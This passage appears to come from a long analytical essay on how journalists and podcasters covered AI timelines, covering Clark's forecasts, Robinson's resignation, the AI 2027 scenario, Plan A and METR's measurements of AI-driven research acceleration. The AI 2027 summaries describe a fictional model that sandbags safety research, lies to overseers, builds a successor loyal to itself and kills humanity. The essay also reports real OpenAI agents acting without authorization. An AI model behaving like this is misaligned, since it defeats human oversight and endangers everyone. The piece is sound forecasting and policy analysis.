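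Klein then asked whether Clark agreed with Amodei that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a couple of years. Clark said only that AI would touch the majority of such jobs, and that the data did not yet clearly show what would happen to them. When pressed for a bet, he guessed that unemployment among college graduates would be higher in three years, "but not by much". He had a few suggestions for government but admitted that "we don't have clear policy ideas", only a generalized anxiety. Part of the reason, he said, was that elected officials respond less to high-level policy talk than to what happens to their constituents, and Anthropic had been able to show them figures on AI use in their own states for only a few months.

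In his bet on unemployment, Clark assumed that AI would by then have caused "pretty tremendous growth in the entire economy". Klein later questioned whether more intelligence would help a country that already fails to carry out its good ideas, but he never asked what the growth forecast was based on. He had reason to ask, because when Clark spoke to Cowen in March 2025, one of the topics was why Clark was "relatively bearish on AI-fueled economic growth", according to Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark* (2025). The two views may be compatible, since someone can be bearish by the standards of an AI lab and still expect much faster growth than most economists do.

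### Thompson and the nuclear comparison

A month later Clark was a guest on Plain English. Thompson (2026) said in *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* that he wanted listeners to hear both sides of the argument over AI. Two weeks earlier the investor Paul Kedrosky had told them that AI was an economic bubble. Thompson thought that if any number could refute this claim, it was Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which had risen from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026.

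This figure is strong evidence that customers want the product, and nobody at Anthropic had to vouch for it on the show. But a company can double its sales while losing money on them, so Kedrosky could still be right. The figure is weaker evidence about AGI, because businesses will pay a lot for a tool that writes good software even if it does little else.

In January, Anthropic's Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Citing that comparison, Thompson asked why American law should let private companies build AI for profit when it doesn't let them build nuclear weapons.

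Amodei had used the nuclear comparison to argue for restrictions on other companies' chip sales. When Thompson applied it to Anthropic, Clark replied with a gentler comparison, saying that AI was like a factory that makes cars, micro-scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society would have to work out how to govern such factories. This is a reasonable description of a general-purpose technology, but it doesn't answer Thompson's question. If a government found that a scooter factory was also making nuclear weapons, it would not leave the factory running while society worked out how to govern it.

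### How Clark's forecasts have turned out

Clark had made his boldest forecast a year before these interviews. In March 2025 he told Politico that AI systems would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in "late 2026, or early 2027." They would be able to navigate every interface, reason by themselves about complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the answer in a blog post titled *Politico*. He wrote that he tends to ignore such hype, especially from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but made a partial exception for Clark because of the quality of Clark's newsletter.

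By June 2026 Clark had a new forecast: he expected recursive self-improvement by around 2028. He discussed the idea that month with the libertarian magazine Reason.

| What Clark expected | Said in | Due | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners, able to work alone, use every interface and operate robots | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | True in some fields, not across the board |
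| AI possibly writing 99% of Anthropic's code | February 2026 | End of 2026 | AI writes most of the code at the leading labs |
| Slightly higher graduate unemployment and a much larger economy | February 2026 | Early 2029 | Too early to judge |
| Recursive self-improvement | June 2026 | Around 2028 | Too early to judge |

The first forecast has done much better than a skeptic would have guessed in March 2025. Models can now work alone for long periods, at least on software. In mathematics they have reached the level Clark described. (There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but proving the Riemann hypothesis would do.)

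The rest of what Clark said looks shakier. In late November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and to fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. If those abilities are still to come, AI cannot yet navigate "all of the interfaces", and its command of robots is modest. But Clark's wording about robots was loose enough that an AI flying a drone badly might satisfy it.

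Klein never asked Clark about this forecast, although by February 2026 it had less than a year left to run. When Klein brought up Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a data center, Clark said he was talking about "a country of junior employees in a data center". Clark was discussing how AI could improve public services, and he added that it could also speed up scientists' work. But junior employees are far less capable than Nobel Prize winners, and it would have been useful to hear whether Clark still believed in his date.

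Clark's new forecast for 2028 is in the range of what other researchers expect, but they disagree a good deal. Erdil told Patel's listeners that there was about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, put the chance above 50%. Clark is predicting less than an intelligence explosion, because AI could start to design its successors without people and still improve only gradually if chips or experiments remained the slowest step.

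### David Robinson, who quit

On October 7, 2026, Klein interviewed David Robinson, who had just left the industry after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarizes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

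Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He cited a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His resignation followed several disclosures about OpenAI agents acting without authorization. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer his objection, because making improvements after each failure is the approach he criticized.

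Klein told Robinson that some technology leaders call AI software and others call it an alien mind, and asked him which it was (Leeman, 2026, *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'*). Robinson chose the alien mind. He said that OpenAI had engineered only the systems around it that grew it, not the thing itself. He also said that nobody fundamentally knows why pre-training works, and that people do it because they have observed that it does. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

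He told Klein that he believed humanity would survive, though the technology could do great harm. Leeman does not mention a date for AGI, but Robinson's remark about pre-training makes timelines less certain in both directions. Buchanan's confidence came from the steady trend in the scaling laws. Without knowing why training works, no one can be sure when that trend will break or which new abilities will appear before it does.

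In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), published on the political news site Talking Points Memo, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, considered how far to trust Robinson. Marshall is skeptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, and he had been looking for a reliable narrator who had seen the work up close. He liked much of what he heard. Robinson did not come from Silicon Valley or from the circles Marshall associates with warnings about extinction. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 with a skepticism much like Marshall's, and after three years there he could not rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk.

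Marshall cautioned that some of Robinson's testimony is second-hand, because Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist and his job was to understand the technical teams' work and explain it to outsiders. Marshall also thought it hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions, and he heard some of those assumptions when Robinson and Klein discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

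The second reservation is good, but it applies more to Robinson's vocabulary than to what he witnessed. A colleague with no interest in alien minds could still have noticed that the launches were too close together. The reservation does apply to the phrase "We grew a mind." "Grew" fairly describes how training works, and Clark's colleagues at Anthropic use the same word, but "mind" is an interpretation, and Robinson's years at OpenAI give him no special authority on it.

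Marshall thought the dispute might not matter much for policy. Robinson wants government to regulate advanced AI somewhat as it regulates nuclear power and aviation, and Marshall found this "eminently reasonable" whether the danger comes from the technology or from reckless and sloppy teams. Two days later, Klein heard the other view from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, his guest in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Narayanan argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for society to learn from them.

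### Interests and access

The main argument for discounting what developers say is that they have a financial interest in being believed. In November 2026 The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* described Anthropic, a small startup three years earlier, as one of the largest companies in the world after its initial public offering. Investors will pay more for its shares if they think it is about to build something as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. Forecasts that its product might take over the world can also raise the share price, because they imply that the product is powerful.

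This suspicion fits Clark's answer to Politico well, but it doesn't explain why he was bearish about growth when he spoke to Cowen that same month, or why he told Klein that Anthropic was losing its grip on its own code. Amodei's recent warnings are harder to classify. By Leeman's account, he said that the industry "must slow down the pace" and that without the right safeguards rogue agents could take over the entire internet within a year. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, but if it bound every company equally, it would also protect those already ahead.

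People who resign have different incentives, and quite a few have. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig quit over advertising in ChatGPT because she feared that the company was creating strong incentives to override its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Shortly afterwards, David Robinson, a safety lead, left OpenAI. He admitted that such announcements had become something of a cliché, but told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

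These people gave up good jobs to criticize their employers, so the alarm inside the labs can't all be marketing. But they mostly complained about conduct. Leike objected to his company's priorities, Hitzig to its business model and Robinson to its haste. Listeners learn little from them about when AGI will arrive. Even Coxon's ten-year window is long, and Coxon drew on much the same evidence as the colleagues who stayed. People who resign over safety can also easily keep the belief in AI's importance that draws many to the labs.

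Developers are worth listening to mainly because they see models before anyone else. Clark follows AI progress for a living, yet he told Klein that he came back from paternity leave "deeply surprised" by the systems his colleagues had built. This access makes developers good sources on the current state of AI. They can report how much of their code it writes, whom they have stopped hiring and what a model does when a test breaks. Outsiders can check some of these reports if a company lets them, as the evaluator METR has since done with Anthropic's internal data.

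Early access helps much less with forecasts. A lab that sees a model a few months before the public has only that much of a head start on a question about 2028. It has no head start on how fast hospitals or insurance companies will change, and Clark warned Klein that software engineering is often a bad guide to the rest of the economy. His later interview with Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway dealt with the same gap. The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* lists the interview's topics, including the slow spread of AI's abilities through the economy and the way corporate data and tacit knowledge constrain adoption.

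In February 2026, Clark told Klein that Anthropic was still building the tools to detect recursive self-improvement, even though it would begin inside a lab and the people there should be the first to know.

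## How they covered scenarios of rapid AI progress

A month after Klein's interview with Buchanan, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI starts to improve itself inside an American company and the government struggles to keep up. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to promise not to disparage the company, according to the notes for Patel's interview with him and Alexander, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance read the story.

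### The story

AI 2027 describes a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 it sells agents that can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks. Its priority is AI that helps with AI research, because the company that automates the most research can outpace its Chinese and American competitors. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms with how fast its staff would improve them without AI. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work produces what would otherwise take a week and a half.

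| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes very fast but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person, and 200,000 copies run at once | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research, and most of the human staff have nothing useful to add | 10 |
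| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research | 50 |

In March, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the world's best coders, each sped up 30 times, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal. This is because experiments still need chips, and Agent-3 isn't good at choosing which experiments to run. That multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress and which OpenBrain's models can't speed up. So in June, when the multiplier reaches 10, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast as normal.

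In the scenario, China nationalizes its AI research and gathers its chips at the world's largest nuclear power plant. In February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US president orders retaliatory cyberattacks, but they do little damage. After that, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down hears that China is only two months behind.

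American officials learn most of what they know from OpenBrain. The Pentagon wants the technology, but its procurement rules delay adoption. In August a few officials draw up a plan in case an AI escapes human control, but nobody is sure what the plan should include. Employment data isn't clearly alarming either. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, unemployment has risen only 1% in a year, and economists are still arguing about the effect. A government that waited for bad employment figures before acting would not have acted by the time Agent-4 controlled much of OpenBrain's daily work.

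In September researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do that work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story splits into two endings when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, with a 6–4 vote in favor in one and 6–4 against in the other.

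In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice. In 2028 America and China create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive red tape. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month, and by late 2029 there are cures for most diseases and poverty has ended. Much of the abundance agenda has been achieved. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the remaining land.

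In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and persuade the company to shut it down. They replace it with models that reason in plain English, so that people can read their plans. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Humans stay in charge, but most of the power belongs to the ten to twenty executives and officials on the committee.

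In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that humanity barely gets by in this ending. The team had tried to write a better one, with a slowdown longer than a few months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. That failure may be the exercise's most useful result for policymakers, because it suggests that the political groundwork for a long slowdown has to be laid before the emergency.

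### What its authors claimed

AI 2027's stated aim is predictive accuracy, though it also calls the task impossible. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Through 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, it says events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

The title of *AI 2027* misled people about the date. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo runs, puts his median at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. The median can fall after the most likely year because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

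Writing a scenario requires spelling out how each event leads to the next, so readers can point to the step that seems wrong. But a scenario can't show how likely the whole chain is. If a story depends on ten developments, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but the team wanted specific ones. It therefore chose particular goals for its fictional AI, even though he gave that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

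A scenario can be unrealistic because it leaves out unlikely events. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, even though it has a roughly even chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* had, if anything, too few crazy events.

He also said that a danger feels more pressing or real in a story than in an abstract argument, which helps explain why the scenario found such a large audience. But the story's vividness isn't evidence that its events will happen, and a reader can easily finish it more confident than the people who wrote it.

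### How their dates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018. By November 2020 it had dropped to about 2030, and it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since. After AI 2027 was published, his median moved later, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035.

Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project objected that some of them had compared his old most likely year with his new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The complaint was fair, but the actual change was still large. In nine months, his median moved more than two years later and Lifland's about three and a half years later.

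Some of the slippage came from errors in the team's model. Lifland told AXRP that a critic who writes as titotal had made some good points about the timelines forecast, and that the team had changed its model in response. He still thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. In December 2025 the team replaced a graph on the *AI 2027* site because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve.

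AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median dates for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. The team said its biggest error was overestimating how much AI would matter to the public, since the survey it tracked had shown no rise. China had also apparently not consolidated its AI companies or made a national push for chips, and the team doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as OpenBrain is by mid-2026 in the story.

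Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10. Using METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, they estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the story. All of the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

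This isn't quite a return to the original forecast, because a superhuman AI researcher need not be able to do every other kind of cognitive work, and the team now forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecasters deserve some credit for publishing each change and giving reasons. But a legislator who followed their medians would have relaxed in January and become alarmed in November, so the dates are a poor guide to when to start preparing.

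### The podcasts

Two hosts adjacent to the abundance movement interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo within about six weeks of the publication of *AI 2027*. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Scott Alexander on the day the scenario came out. Patel went in skeptical, and said he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing.

Patel pointed out that every stage of AI development had turned out to be harder than the strongest optimists expected. Call center workers still had their jobs, even though the work looked easy to automate. Alexander disagreed, saying that surveys of experts had mostly been too pessimistic about AI progress and that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for AGI from about 2050 to about 2030 in five years. Both had a point, since the strongest optimists had expected progress too early, while the average forecaster had expected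 it too late.

Patel also asked why language models, which have read nearly everything, had not made a single discovery by connecting two known facts, as a person once did in linking magnesium deficiency to migraines. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained them to do it. He said people have long declared the whole approach doomed because of some limitation that newer models overcome a year or two later. After the mathematical results of 2026, his answer looks much better than the objection. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed Patel among the people who had updated their timelines and reported that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

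The Times covered the subject in more apocalyptic terms. In May, Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* by asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, would be operational, and whether people would merge with a "machine god" or die by their own creation. The transcript was headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". That forecast is close to the race ending, in which December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control. But Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028, and the headline presented his most likely year as a flat prediction.

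In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complained that podcasts including Patel's, Lex Fridman's and Hard Fork were "all in on AI 2027" and had refused to let him reply. He called such scenarios practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading people that AGI is imminent.

His complaint is only partly fair to Patel, who spent much of the interview arguing with his guests. But both guests were coauthors, and a host who has studied for a few weeks can't replace a researcher who disagrees. The marketing charge is weaker, because Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune in OpenAI equity to criticize the company. That is good evidence that he means what he says, but it is no evidence that his dates are right, and the labs may benefit from his story anyway.

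In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote an article with two of their critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* had come out in the same month as *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two camps agreed on. They noted that both essays had found many more readers than they expected.

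### Thompson's economic scenario

Thompson approached the subject through economics. In November 2025, after several episodes on whether AI was a bubble, he asked on Plain English what would happen to the economy if AGI were a few years or a decade away. His guest in The Ringer's *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* was Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who used to study financial crises. The episode's premise was an AI that does nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do.

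Thompson challenged the premise, asking why anyone should believe AI executives when they have to convince investors that they are building something gigantic. Korinek agreed that AGI by the end of the decade was still a bet, and that the frenzy around AI startups had the hallmarks of a bubble. He took the bet seriously because models had improved predictably with more computing power and because the progress he saw in his own work kept astonishing him. He also argued that the human brain proves a neural network can be generally intelligent.

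The point about the brain shows at most that AGI is possible, and it would have been just as true in 1950. Korinek's experience with the models is better evidence, since he regularly writes guides to using them in research. But any predicted date depends mostly on the scaling trend, which Buchanan had also relied on. Thompson's listeners therefore heard from someone new who had no AI lab to finance, but they got little new evidence about timing.

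The episode then covered jobs, wages, prices and politics, including policies that might prevent what the show notes call an "AGI Great Depression". One topic was Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines can't speed up becomes relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper. If AI takes over office work but robots lag behind, electricians could become scarce and earn more while accountants lose their jobs. If robots catch up within a year or so, as they do in *AI 2027*, electricians' jobs are at risk too.

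Because the discussion was conditional, Thompson could take the warning seriously without endorsing a date. That is a sensible way for a journalist to use a scenario, but a listener who thinks AGI is 30 years away could enjoy the episode and see no reason to hurry.

### A plan to delay superintelligence

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published a second scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

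The governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify that the other complies. They use the extra decade to work out how to keep AI under human control. Axios adds that the plan would force AI labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, avoiding the small ruling committee of the earlier slowdown ending. Alexander, who contributed some writing but is not a coauthor this time, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint system of regulation. He suggests asking any politician with an AI proposal where it would lead, and whether that is as good as Plan A.

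Even this slowdown would be extremely fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, economic growth would be "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. *Abundance* opens in a 2050 where people still have jobs, so Klein and Thompson's utopia is much less drastic than the option Kokotajlo's group considers cautious.

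Kokotajlo has tried to win over people who like growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, and he argued that people can enjoy the growth and abundance only if they avoid the risks. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had already criticized the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

On Lawfare's podcast Scaling Laws, the host described the group's method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. This is a good way to check whether a plan is consistent. But in Plan A the governments behave as the group hopes they will, so the story isn't evidence that they would agree to any of it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause and the president turns them down because America is winning.

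*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, takes a less ambitious approach. It sets out how the United States could prepare to "pace" automated AI research by moving resources from the riskiest work toward making automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI. According to the post, pacing may not be worthwhile, especially since government might regulate badly, so the post recommends measures aimed only at serious and irreversible harms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and innovation policy think tank, makes the same case in a report and thinks AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today.

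Abundance commentators often fear clumsy regulation, and here that fear makes them cautious about slowing AI. Plan A depends on two rival governments carrying out a difficult agreement for a decade. The pacing proposal requires less of government, and the United States could start on it without China, but it may be too little if Kokotajlo is right about 2027.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, disagreed mainly about how likely Kokotajlo is to be right when they met on Patel's podcast in late November 2026. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, or 10–20% for the very fast feedback loop that would produce such AI within three years.

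They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", which is recursive self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips, with each model using them more efficiently than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If a new model doubles the speed of research and the next equal improvement takes 50% more work, that improvement arrives in three-quarters of the time and progress accelerates. If it takes three times the work, it takes one and a half times as long and progress slows.

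Erdil told Patel that there isn't enough evidence to be confident of the first outcome. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slowed the companies down.

The two have access to much the same public evidence, so their disagreement suggests how little that evidence settles. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that in either case the world needs a sensible plan. A government doesn't normally ignore a 20% chance of something this big. The gap matters more for deciding how much to give up. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, and his median for full automation is 2040. If he is right, the world will probably get much of the delay that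 Plan A calls for even without a treaty.

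## Measured progress and the case that adoption will be slow

Kokotajlo and Erdil argued mostly about measurements, but the columnists had begun with their own experience. Klein was a good judge of the paper on Madison that Deep Research wrote for him in early 2025, because he knew what his own research teams could do. But it was one paper, and he could judge its quality without knowing how long it would take to check its references.

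Even people who know a job well can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools were making them faster. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code, but it is still a good reason to discount first-hand impressions from that spring, including Klein's.

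The trial decided at random whether programmers could use AI on each task, so they had to be willing to do any task they offered without it. In the second round, by February 2026, many expected AI to help so much that they held back the tasks where they thought it would matter most. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of AI's benefit was probably a lower bound, since the trial was likely missing the keenest users. The programmers' reluctance is only weak evidence that the tools had improved, because programmers had misjudged how much AI helped them a year earlier.

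### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every five months over those three years, and about every three months in the final six months of that period.

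METR's headline figures are for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon at an 80% success rate is much shorter. It reached three hours only in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks the model will fail has to check everything, which may cost as much as the work itself.

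In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just reached the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. James Pethokoukis, who greets his readers as fellow supporters of growth and abundance, wrote that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. His article, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, appeared in *Faster, Please!*

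### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Time horizons come from tests of finished models, so they don't show whether AI is speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Clark had told Klein that Anthropic could not yet measure this properly. METR studied the question inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

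Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

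When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the doubling would be partly an artifact of those low scores. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the doubling could be real.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

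Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even those who saw it were unsure what it showed. This leaves the index as the main public evidence for the doubling, and METR's judgment as the main public evidence for the 80%. That judgment is much more credible than Clark's word. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, and it disclosed that one of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic received during the project. But it also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions.

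Summaries of the finding can easily omit the qualification about well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarized it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that much of the evidence concerns problems with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Lorica still thought the central finding significant, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

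Many observers had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and notes that people inside the labs had been saying as much all along. He concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models that Anthropic has not released, so an outsider could reasonably have doubted it before November.

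### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means four units. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, she uses a range of two to three.

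Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling output then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. She adds an allowance for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

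Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. If labor counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, tripling the output would take about five times the labor instead of nine. The staff's figure is also a self-report, and self-reports were wrong in METR's own trial, though an error big enough to make a slowdown look like a twelvefold gain would be remarkable.

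Thomas Kwa, also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since writing code is only part of the work. But Kwa (2026) found that all of his economic models implied coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. That is a big assumption, since an agent can easily write three lines where a person would write one. Others at METR disagreed with him.

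Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, and she intends "naive" as a real caveat. The extrapolation assumes that each round of improvement will be enough to produce the next. Erdil doubts this, and a single doubling isn't enough evidence to tell whether it's true.

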